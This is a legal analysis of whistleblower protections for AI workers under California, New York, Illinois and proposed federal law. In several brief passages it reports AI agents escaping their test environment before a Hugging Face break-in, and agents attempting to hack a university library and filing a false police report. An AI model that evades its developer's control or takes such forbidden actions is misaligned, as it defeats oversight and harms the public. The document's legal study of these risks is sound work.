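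Several other changes narrowed the category. The July version, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it, would have covered the twenty poisoners if they belonged to one scheme. It also covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it omits a model that lets a criminal shut down hospitals across a state under his own direction, even though it covers one that helps him build a chemical weapon. In the July version, the worker needed to show only that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. Legislators later added the requirement of a "specific and substantial danger".

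The San Francisco Public Press reported that many of the late changes came between 2 and 5 September. Wiener told its reporter that he could not recall the details. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, said that AI companies had raised concerns about trade secrets and bad publicity. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists the removal of contractors among changes made to meet opponents' objections.

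### The case for a narrow law, and against it

The Institute for Law & AI worries that a harm threshold so hard to calculate will discourage potential whistleblowers. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that a worker would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove how much damage was coming. She overstated the test, since the law requires reasonable cause, not proof. But Rosenberg follows such bills professionally, and an engineer who reads the statute may well get the same impression.

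Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, similarly argues that companies will litigate every qualifying phrase, making cases long and expensive. She also notes that the statute doesn't specify compensation such as back pay, though the Institute expects a worker who wins to receive damages under the Labor Code. The state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a company with revenue of $500 million.

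The Institute objects that a risk of 49 deaths is apparently too small to report. Strictly, a risk of 50 deaths is also too small. The problem is less common than it sounds, because a worker who expects 49 deaths can usually point to a fair chance of more. It arises when something caps the harm, such as the number of seats on a bus that an AI system drives. The public seems to gain little from letting a company fire someone for telling the Attorney General that its model might kill everyone on that bus. The AI Whistleblower Initiative raised a similar concern about an employee who had good grounds to expect $500 million in damage, and noted that a danger may at first "just 'look odd'".

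One argument for limiting the law to people responsible for critical safety incidents is that their warnings should be better informed. The Institute accepts that they are probably the best placed to judge the risks. But the same reasoning supports including outside red-teamers, who may know as much about a model's dangers as any employee.

Companies also want to know in advance which reports the law protects. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked for a "brightline threshold", according to the Assembly committee's September analysis. They called "specific and substantial danger" subjective and pointed out that researchers often disagree about what is risky. The phrase does leave room for interpretation, but the groups wanted protection to stay tied to illegal acts, which would leave out the lawful dangers that SB 53 was meant to cover. They also said that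 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of dangers to public health or safety, though the Act covers only reports of violations. The number 50 isn't a bright line either, because nobody can count the casualties before a disaster happens.

Gandhi made the argument from trade secrets, saying that if too many people qualified for protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies. This is a good reason not to protect leaks to newspapers or competitors, but a weaker one for excluding contractors, who already know the secrets of the models they test and could report them only to officials or within the company. LegiScan's *Bill Text* also shows that covered employees' reports are exempt from public records requests. There may also be few potential whistleblowers, since the AI Whistleblower Initiative put the number of people in a position to make such reports in the hundreds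 or low thousands.

The best defence of the narrow wording is probably that Newsom might have vetoed a stronger bill, which would then have protected nobody. He had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier, and SB 53 won the support of Anthropic, one of the companies it was written to regulate. But nothing in the public record suggests that the single-incident rule or the exclusion of contractors persuaded him to sign.

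### The first year

No lawsuit under section 1107.1 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The early guidance is sparse and sometimes overstates the law's protection. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a practice guide for California lawyers, says the law protects reports of "illegal activities or safety violations" and lets employees report safety risks without fear. A covered employee who took this literally might report a danger threatening thirty people and find that she had no protection. The Office of Emergency Services' guidance for companies, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, sets out large developers' duty to send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It doesn't help a worker judge whether she has reasonable cause.

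The closest case concerns events before the law took effect. Devin Kim, an early employee of xAI, sued the company in June 2026, according to BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, days before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders. He says he had repeatedly warned them that its chatbot, Grok, lacked safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and help with weapons. The law firm's summary says that section 1102.5 protects reports of threats to public health or safety, but the section covers only reports of legal violations.

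SB 53 might not have helped Kim much even if it had been in force. The law does not list discrimination or misinformation among the ways a catastrophe could occur. His warning about weapons could have qualified, but he led work on research tools, and xAI could have argued that he was not responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 led to lawsuits of another kind. In November, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its AI agents had escaped their test environment in the weeks before the attack, and says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The same month, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI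 and four other AI developers. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), concerns a series of such incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

Neither complaint came from a whistleblower, but the Attorney General's allegations show what an OpenAI employee would have faced if she had noticed the signs in June. The agents had escaped by evading their developer's control, which is one of the routes to catastrophe listed in the law. But to report the danger, she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that it threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in property, perhaps because the agents might reach a hospital or a power grid. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the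 public about its safeguards. If those policies were part of its published framework, or the statements concerned catastrophic risk, any employee could have reported a violation without estimating the damage.

She could not have relied as easily on the duty to report incidents. The July 2025 draft treated a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it damaged property, but the enacted law requires death or bodily injury, and the break-in apparently injured nobody. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad American duty for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model that has not yet caused concrete harm. Members of the public can send reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the text at Counsel Stack calls for the date of the incident and an explanation of why it qualifies, so this channel is no use for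 warning about an incident that hasn't happened.

Covered employees may already have sent the Attorney General's office warnings that are not public. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised information about the warnings it has reviewed.

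## New York and Illinois

California needed a special provision for AI workers who report danger because its general whistleblowing law protects only reports of lawbreaking. General laws in New York and Illinois already protected reports of danger in any industry. When New York regulated frontier AI, its legislators dropped a proposed whistleblower clause and left AI workers to rely on the general law. Illinois adopted California's clause almost word for word and kept its general law as well. Both states' AI laws take effect on 1 January 2027, unless Congress pre-empts them first.

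### Section 740 before and after 2022

New York's general whistleblowing law for private-sector workers is section 740 of the Labor Law. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740* reproduces the old wording, which protected a worker who reported a breach of law "which violation creates and presents a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Except in cases of health care fraud, which had its own provision, the worker was protected only if there was both an actual breach and such a danger.

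Courts have rejected claims that lacked an actual violation or a substantial and specific danger to the public. In a 1989 decision published by Leagle, a court held that a worker who had reported unlawful activity could not sue without alleging such a danger. Jeffrey Katz alleged that his employer, Quality Building Services, kept failing to check whether job applicants could legally work in the United States. He lost because this created no such danger, according to the order on FindLaw. In the New York Appellate Division's *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group, Inc* (2003), the employer won without a trial because the worker had not shown "an actual violation" that created such a danger.

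These decisions don't define the danger in any detail. Katz's case establishes that breaking an immigration rule isn't enough, but none of the three judgments weighs a small chance of a very large harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 28 October 2021, and it took effect in January 2022. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects a worker who reports a practice that she reasonably believes either breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Katz could probably now rely on the first provision, and a worker who reports a dangerous but lawful practice can rely on the second. The danger must be both substantial and specific, and the worker must believe that the employer's practice poses it. Some summaries overstated the change. The business journal CNYBJ, for example, reported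 that a worker need only believe that "substantial or specific danger" is possible.

Employers can still dispute the worker's belief. In the New York State Courts' *Cueto, Nicole vs. Jura Pentium Inc* (2025), the company argued that the worker could not establish a reasonable belief that it had broken any law. Cases like this do little to clarify the danger category, because a worker who reports a violation no longer has to mention danger. The obvious guide for a judge who has to interpret that category is the federal employees' statute, which uses the same phrase. New York judges don't have to adopt the *Chambers* factors, but if they do, the improbability of a disaster will count against the worker.

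### The clause that New York dropped

Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 with a whistleblower clause written for AI. To be protected under the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a worker needed reasonable cause to believe that a large developer's activities posed "an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm". The clause applied even if the developer was obeying the law. Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways.

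The word "unreasonable" would have helped workers who warn of unlikely disasters. A risk can be unreasonable because the company could easily avoid it, even if the risk is too small to call substantial. If a week's work on safeguards would remove a 2 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths, releasing the model without that work would be hard to defend.

Legislators removed the clause before they passed the bill in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports Bores's explanation that the Labor Law already covered "most (if not all) of the conduct" the clause addressed.

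That explanation was stronger for the bill they passed than for the law New York finally enacted. The June version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A dangerous release could therefore have been a violation, and section 740 protects reports of violations.

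Even then, the tester who found that a model helps with biological weapons might have struggled to show that the harm counted. The March version counted an attacker's harm if the developer had made it "substantially easier or more likely". By June, the attacker's conduct also had to be foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of what the developer did, and an attack with a 2 per cent chance of happening is hard to call probable.

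Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of it with California's text. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement deleted the ban on dangerous releases. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no whistleblower section, but it uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the threshold of more than 50 people, the single incident, the three routes and the exclusions.

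The definition therefore doesn't limit what a New York worker may report. It mainly determines what developers must assess and disclose, and workers can report breaches of those duties under section 740. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes "in detail" how it handles catastrophic risks. The Department of Financial Services can add reporting and publication requirements, and workers can report breaches of these too, because section 740 covers regulations as well as statutes.

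### How far section 740 fills the gap

Bores was right about most of the subject matter. Section 740 sets no harm threshold and doesn't list the ways harm must come about, so a worker can report that an AI system might kill 49 people on a bus, whether or not safety is part of her job. She can tell a supervisor, legislator, regulator or the police, and the law also protects her if she objects to a dangerous practice or refuses to take part in it.

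Section 740 offers better remedies than the dropped clause, which provided for a court order and a penalty of up to $10,000, payable to the worker. Under section 740, a worker can have a jury trial and may win reinstatement, lost pay and legal costs, plus punitive damages if the employer's conduct was wilful, malicious or wanton.

But the dropped clause would have let the tester go straight to the Attorney General. Under section 740, she must first make a good faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. If she tells her manager on Monday and the company plans to release the model on Friday, she may not know whether four days counts as a reasonable opportunity.

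She can skip this step if there is "an imminent and serious danger". This exception doesn't mention her belief, so a judge might require the danger to be real, and her employer would argue that a possible attack next year isn't imminent. A safer exception applies if she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows about the practice and won't correct it. This would cover a case where her manager had read her results and approved the release.

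The general law also lets companies do more to keep people quiet, because Section 740 forbids only retaliation. The dropped clause forbade a developer to "prevent" a disclosure, which would have covered a restrictive contract even if the company never enforced it.

New York's Section 740 covers individuals who work as independent contractors, as long as they are not employers themselves. It therefore protects a freelance red-teamer, whom California's AI law excludes, but she might lose that protection if she hired an assistant.

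A red-teamer employed by a testing firm is in a weaker position. Section 740 protects reports about a practice "of the employer", but her employer is the testing firm, and the dangerous model belongs to its client. If the client complains and the firm fires her, the firm can argue that she did not report anything it was doing. The dropped clause addressed this by binding contractors as well as developers and protecting reports about the developer's activities. It also covered unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm, whereas section 740 requires "wages or other remuneration".

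MultiState points out that most major AI developers are in California. Section 740 may give substantial protection to an AI company's staff in New York, but it would probably not protect their colleagues in San Francisco.

### The Illinois statute

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its definition of catastrophic risk matches California's, with a threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Utah's HB 286 used the same numbers in 2026 but did not become law.

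Section 20 protects a covered employee who reports a breach of the Act, or a catastrophic risk that creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public's health or safety. As in California, she needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows the breach or danger. The Act defines covered employees as California does, but its list of critical safety incidents is slightly narrower. It includes the theft of a model's weights only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, while California also includes thefts that lead to property damage. Security staff therefore have a somewhat weaker claim to be covered in Illinois. Neither state's definition of a covered employee includes outside contractors.

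Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The good-faith test is the same as California's, as are the duties to update the worker and inform directors. These requirements distinguish the Illinois law only from New York's AI law, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists "enhanced internal whistleblower reporting obligations" among its distinctive features.

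Illinois does go further than California in these respects:

- A covered employee can report to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, as well as to the Attorney General and federal authorities.
- From 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with that agency, naming their owners and offices. A worker can report one that contains false information.
- From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they are following the rules on frameworks and transparency. A worker can report a failure to do so.
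- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, so a worker can report a breach sooner.

Section 20 does not include auditors among the people who may receive a protected report, though the auditor would be a natural person to tell about a dangerous model. The auditor also does not have to check whether the company retaliates against whistleblowers.

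The text has its own weaknesses. The duty to publish and follow a framework does not begin until 2028, so workers can't report a breach of it under this Act during the law's first year. The exemption from public records requests refers to employee reports made "under Section 30", but employees report under section 20. A judge would probably treat this as a drafting error, but an anxious employee might not want to rely on that.

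Enforcement is a bigger problem, because the Act creates no private right to sue and sets no civil penalty for retaliation. A worker fired in retaliation would probably have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act.

### What the special category adds

The general Illinois law already protects any employee who has a "good faith belief" that the employer's practice poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The text appears in the Senate's version of SB 315, published by the Illinois General Assembly. The three laws compare like this:

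| | New York section 740 | Illinois Whistleblower Act | Illinois AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, former employees and individual contractors in any industry | Employees in any industry | Covered employees of frontier developers |
| Danger | Substantial and specific | Substantial and specific | Specific and substantial, resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Harm threshold | None | None | More than 50 people or over $1 billion, in a single incident |
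| Belief | Reasonable belief | Good faith belief | Reasonable cause to believe |
| Must she tell her employer before the government? | Usually | No | No |

The Illinois Whistleblower Act should already cover any danger that meets the AI Act's definition, so the special category adds no subject matter. The general law's test of belief also appears easier to meet. "Good faith belief" most naturally means an honest belief, although a judge could require some basis for it or, like the English judges in *Street*, ask about motive.

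This may protect some employees whom California's law does not. The engineer who lost her job after anonymously reporting a friend's remark about a nerve agent recipe would probably lose a retaliation claim in California, because hearsay did not give her reasonable cause. In Illinois, the general law protects an honest report to a supervisor, officer or board member, and the company must share reports from the channel with its officers and directors. She could fairly argue that the general law covers her, though the company could reply that she had not told any of them herself.

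The special law does add some useful provisions that New York's general law lacks. It forbids policies and contracts that stop a covered employee from making a protected report, requires an anonymous reporting channel, and lets her tell another covered employee who can investigate the problem, even if that person isn't her supervisor.

### Whether it raises the bar

A special category could also take protection away. Suppose a product engineer in Chicago reports that a model might help someone poison thirty people. Her employer could argue that Illinois has a specific law for AI dangers, which has a threshold of more than 50 people and protects only certain people who report, and that she should not be able to use the general law to avoid those limits. Judges sometimes let a specific statute override a general one.

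Two provisions of SB 315 slightly support the employer's argument. One preserves the Whistleblower Act, "including" the right of employees who are not covered to report violations of the AI Act. The other adds a protection to the Whistleblower Act for reporting those violations, as BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms. Neither provision mentions reports of danger by people who are not covered employees.

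The argument should still fail. Section 20 provides that it "does not impair or limit" the Whistleblower Act, and "including" introduces an example, not a complete list. Section 30 separately preserves rights under other laws. The engineer in Chicago should therefore be able to use the general danger category even though her warning falls below the AI threshold. Legislators could have removed the doubt by adding "or dangers" after "violations".

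New York's employers have fewer arguments because the state has no special category. They could point out that legislators considered and rejected a clause for AI, but Bores said this was because workers already had most of this protection, and the final Act preserves existing rights.

Under these provisions, a judge can still use the AI definition to interpret the general law. In deciding whether an AI danger is "substantial", the judge might take the figure of 50 people as a guide, although ordinary injuries have been enough under the federal employees' statute. The definition could also help a worker, because Illinois legislators evidently thought that a "foreseeable and material" risk of catastrophe could create a specific and substantial danger even if the catastrophe isn't likely. The bioweapon tester could cite the definition if her employer called a 2 per cent risk too improbable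 to count.

The special category may have more effect on what workers think they can report. Illinois developers must notify covered employees of their rights "under this Section", meaning the AI provisions, but the notice need not explain that the general law covers smaller dangers. A tester worried about thirty deaths could read an accurate notice about catastrophic risk and conclude that she has no protection.

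## Federal AI bills in the United States

No federal statute specifically covers AI whistleblowers, but several bills in Congress would affect them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect whistleblowers who report danger from AI in any industry, without requiring that the danger threaten a minimum number of deaths. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on catastrophic risk, does not ban retaliation and would displace parts of the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

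### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill is S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem, but not those who report to the press.

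Under the U.S. Senate's text, a worker could report any of these:

- a lapse in security that "could potentially" let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means
- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI
- "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

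None of these has a harm threshold, so the bill could cover much smaller dangers than California's AI law does. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. A warning like hers would rarely involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

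The category for security lapses is the easiest for a worker to meet. An engineer who finds that a former employee's password still opens the server holding a model's weights could report it without estimating whether a spy would try the password or what the spy would do with the model. But the category covers only technology that a person might acquire. If a model breaks out of its test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the escape would not qualify unless the same weakness would let somebody take the model.

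The category for violations is narrow because it covers only federal law, and the states have passed most of the rules on AI safety. A worker who reported a breach of California's SB 53 would have to rely on California law for protection.

The danger category uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the federal employees' statute and adds national security. It also refers to a danger that AI "may pose", and a generous judge could read "may" as lowering the likelihood required. But the danger must still be substantial and specific, so the *Chambers* factors would probably apply.

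### "Failure to appropriately respond"

Under this wording, a worker who reports a danger must reasonably believe both that it exists and that somebody has failed to respond to it appropriately.

The bill doesn't specify whose failure a report must concern. A red-teamer employed by a testing firm could therefore report a failure by the firm's client, and the firm could not punish her for it. New York's general whistleblowing law may not protect her, since it covers only the practices "of the employer".

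The phrase causes the most trouble for a worker who reports promptly. Suppose the bioweapon tester tells her manager about her results the same day, and the company fires her the next morning. The company could argue that nobody had failed to respond, because nobody else knew about the danger when she spoke. She might reasonably answer that the company had already failed by building the model without adequate safeguards, but people don't usually "respond" to a danger they haven't noticed. She would have a much better claim if she had waited a month while her managers did nothing.

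An employer that is already acting can respond differently. Suppose the company has opened a review and added a filter that the tester thinks is easy to beat. The company will say that it responded and that she merely disagrees about how. Energy Northwest won on similar grounds against Sanders, the nuclear manager who objected to the grade his company gave a report about a missing badge. The tester's best evidence would be a jailbreak that defeats the filter. Without one, she would need a standard for an appropriate response, which the bill doesn't provide. If rivals use the same kind of filter, the company can call its response normal. It may also have taken steps she hasn't heard about.

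Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend deleting the phrase. They call it unprecedented in federal whistleblowing law and expect courts to need years to settle its meaning. They also object that an employer could cite any response, "however cosmetic", as a defence. They overstate the burden when they write that a worker would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, since the bill requires only a reasonable belief. But the worker would still also need good grounds for thinking the response inadequate, and managers hold most of the evidence about that.

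Deleting the phrase requiring a failure seems right, although it does limit the law to cases in which the company may be handling a danger badly. Testers at AI companies report dangers every week as part of their job. If every such report were a protected disclosure, a tester dismissed for careless work could point to dozens of them and argue that one had contributed to the decision. But the employer could already defeat a weak claim by proving that it would have dismissed her anyway, and a company that is managing the danger well has little reason to punish someone for describing it. If Congress keeps the phrase, it could apply it only to reports that leave the company, so that a first warning to a manager would always be protected.

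### The July 2026 amendments

Gitau and colleagues wrote their proposals for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. They support the bill and want Congress to pass it, preferably in a stronger form. Their main changes, apart from deleting the phrase, are these:

| Subject | The bill now | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Federal law only | Add state laws on AI, and reports to state regulators |
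| Who may report | Employees and contractors | Add anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement |
| Penalties | None beyond what the worker recovers | Fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue per violation, plus criminal penalties |
| Proof | The report must be a contributing factor | Presume retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of the report |
| Compensation | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Cover company shares explicitly |
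| Silencing | Workers cannot sign away their rights under the bill | Forbid companies to impede or discourage reports |
| The press | No protection | Protect public disclosure if other reporting has failed or is futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious |

They also want to protect people who refuse unlawful orders or help a colleague report, and to forbid retaliation that targets a worker's visa status.

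The change to who may report would matter most for spotting dangerous models. AI companies often let outside organisations evaluate a model before release under a partnership rather than a paid contract. An evaluator may see that the company has published only its favourable results. The bill would ban her employer from firing her for reporting this, but the AI company, which does not employ her, could still cut off her access or press her employer to reassign her. The amendments would extend the ban to any entity that can influence her work under a written contract.

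Financial whistleblowing law shows the risk of narrow definitions. Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the Act to subsidiaries in 2010.

The proposed fine would also change a company's financial incentives. For a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, a fine of 1 per cent would be $50 million, compared with California's maximum of $10,000.

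Section 1102.5 already protects employees in California when they report violations, so the main gains from adding state law would be double back pay and protection for contractors.

### A test based on reducing risk

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes another proposal, H. Wu's test, which none of the federal bills uses. The only question under this test is whether the worker reasonably believes that her disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely; the employer's response is irrelevant.

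The test can be applied even when an employer is already acting on the problem. If the company has fixed it, a report would change nothing, but if the company relies on a filter that doesn't work, a report could still lower the risk. The test also limits which channels a whistleblower can use, without a separate rule. Telling the Attorney General about a jailbreak may make an attack less likely, while posting the jailbreak online would make one more likely and so fail the test.

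However, to judge whether her report would lower the risk, a worker has to predict what the recipient will do. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths, and an agency that acted on her report would halve that chance. If there is a one in four chance that the agency acts, her report lowers the probability by 0.25 percentage points and the expected deaths by 25. A worker who tests the model knows it well, but she may know nothing about the agency. An employer could also argue that telling an agency with no power to stop a release cannot lower the risk, which would leave workers with the least protection where oversight is weakest.

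One objection to the test is that it sets no minimum reduction. Legislators could answer this by requiring a "material" reduction, but the worker would then have to estimate probabilities after all. Legislators would also have to define a catastrophic incident, probably with a harm threshold.

### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Section 113, on whistleblowers, copies most of the Senate bill's reporting channels and remedies but drops the category for security lapses. The section defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law, without mentioning danger.

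Section 113 also protects, by cross-reference, "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of section 2302(b), the federal employees' statute. One of those paragraphs covers disclosures of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A worker relying on that paragraph would not have to show that anyone had failed to respond.

The cross-reference is a risky way to define a danger category. The federal paragraph it cites concerns disclosures by government employees and job applicants, so a company could argue that its engineers cannot make a disclosure "under" it. The engineers should win, because otherwise the cross-reference would add almost nothing to a section about private employers. But the cross-reference doesn't mention AI, and the draft's definition of an employer covers nearly every business. Read literally, it would let a bakery employee report a faulty oven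 or gross mismanagement. A judge who thought Congress could not have meant this might narrow the clause unpredictably. Writing out the danger category in full would avoid both problems.

The draft would also impose transparency and audit duties on frontier developers, which would give workers more violations to report. The audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, while Section 113 has no expiry date.

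### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, with Trahan as a co-sponsor. The bill, H.R. 9925, reuses many of the draft's provisions on frontier AI but leaves out section 113. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists no whistleblower section, and none of the bill's nine sections forbids retaliation. The summary gives no reason for the omission, which may be procedural, since a section enforced by the Labor Department could have sent the bill to another committee.

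The bill would create a confidential channel for members of the public, presumably including employees, to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. An official would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review one from the public. People using the channel would be asked for the date of the incident, as they are on California's form, so it would not suit a warning given before an incident happens. A separate channel for reports of catastrophic risk would be open only to large developers themselves.

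Workers could still rely on some new duties imposed on developers. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, whereas California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Large developers would have to follow frameworks that met federal minimum requirements, so they could not protect themselves by promising very little. Employees could report breaches of these duties under general state laws such as section 1102.5.

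The bill would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

The definition of catastrophic risk is close to California's and has the same harm threshold. "Imminent" therefore describes the risk, not the deaths. If a released model creates a 2 per cent chance of a mass poisoning in the next five years, the poisoning may be distant and unlikely, but the risk, if material, is already present. Companies would object that this reading gives "imminent" almost no effect, because every risk from an existing model is already present. A judge might agree and look for greater urgency. Still, the definition is explicit,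 and it suits unlikely disasters better than the word's usual meaning does.

The Secretary could halt a model on evidence that might not be enough to protect the employee who supplied it. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the employee would have to show good grounds for believing that a substantial and specific danger existed and that there had been a failure to respond to it. The FRONTIER Act would give the employee no protection.

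### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act also sets a benchmark for acceptable risk. A developer's precautions must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and magnitude of both. Licensed outside organisations would apply this benchmark to the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

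The Supreme Court's test of materiality for investors also multiplies probability by magnitude, but it doesn't subtract benefits. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing 10,000 deaths, or 200 expected deaths, and its use in medicine should save 500 lives. The model would meet the benchmark because its benefits exceed its harm, so the definition would not clearly require a week's work on safeguards that would halve the risk. The "unreasonable" risk in the clause that New York dropped would fit that case better.

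A worker who tests the model would find the benchmark very hard to use. She knows how the model helps an attacker, but she has no special knowledge of how many patients it will save, and her employer can produce optimistic forecasts. The bill doesn't ask her to weigh these risks and benefits. It fines companies for offences such as denying the outside organisation access or misstating their response to its findings, but not merely for missing the benchmark. A report that a model's risks outweigh its benefits might therefore not count as a report of a violation.

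### Would federal law override the state protections?

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- what developers disclose about catastrophic risk
- outside audits and verification
- the incident reports that developers make to governments.

According to Rep. Trahan's office, the clause targets laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

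The clause exempts generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, so section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act would remain in force.

The special protections in California and Illinois target AI developers, so this exemption would not cover them. They should probably survive anyway, because a ban on firing whistleblowers falls outside all three areas. The clause deals with what developers tell others, not with what employees do. The anonymous internal channel is more open to challenge. California requires a company to update the worker every month on its investigation, and a company could argue that this is a disclosure to a "person" about how it manages catastrophic risk. A judge could reasonably treat the requirement as an employment rule instead.

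Even if these sections survived, they would cover less. California and Illinois protect reports that a company has broken the state's own AI rules, and states could no longer enforce many of those rules. The sections would still protect reports of catastrophic risk.

The meaning of "new" is also unclear. A state could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because they took effect before the federal bill. That argument contradicts the summary, but the summary is not part of the law.

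The June draft had a broader clause that would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. A company might have argued that a whistleblowing law for frontier developers regulates development. The FRONTIER Act's clause has no expiry date. In either bill, a sentence preserving state laws against retaliation would make clear that the bill does not override them.

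### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Whistleblower part | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | Before a Senate committee since 15 May 2025, with a companion bill in the House |
| Amendment to the annual defence bill | Yes, with nearly identical protections | Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced it in June 2026; its fate is unclear |
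| Great American AI Act | Yes | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Before two House committees since 23 July 2026 |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill | Unknown | Negotiations at a standstill on 29 September 2026 |

Sayidali and colleagues thought the defence bill gave Grassley's proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress passes such a bill every year.

FRONTIER Act co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI models after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed no action since the bill's introduction.

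Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, have been preparing a separate bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that companies and advocacy groups were commenting on an unpublished draft. An Anthropic researcher had shaken lawmakers by resigning and warning that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". None of the federal bills would protect such a general warning made directly to the public.

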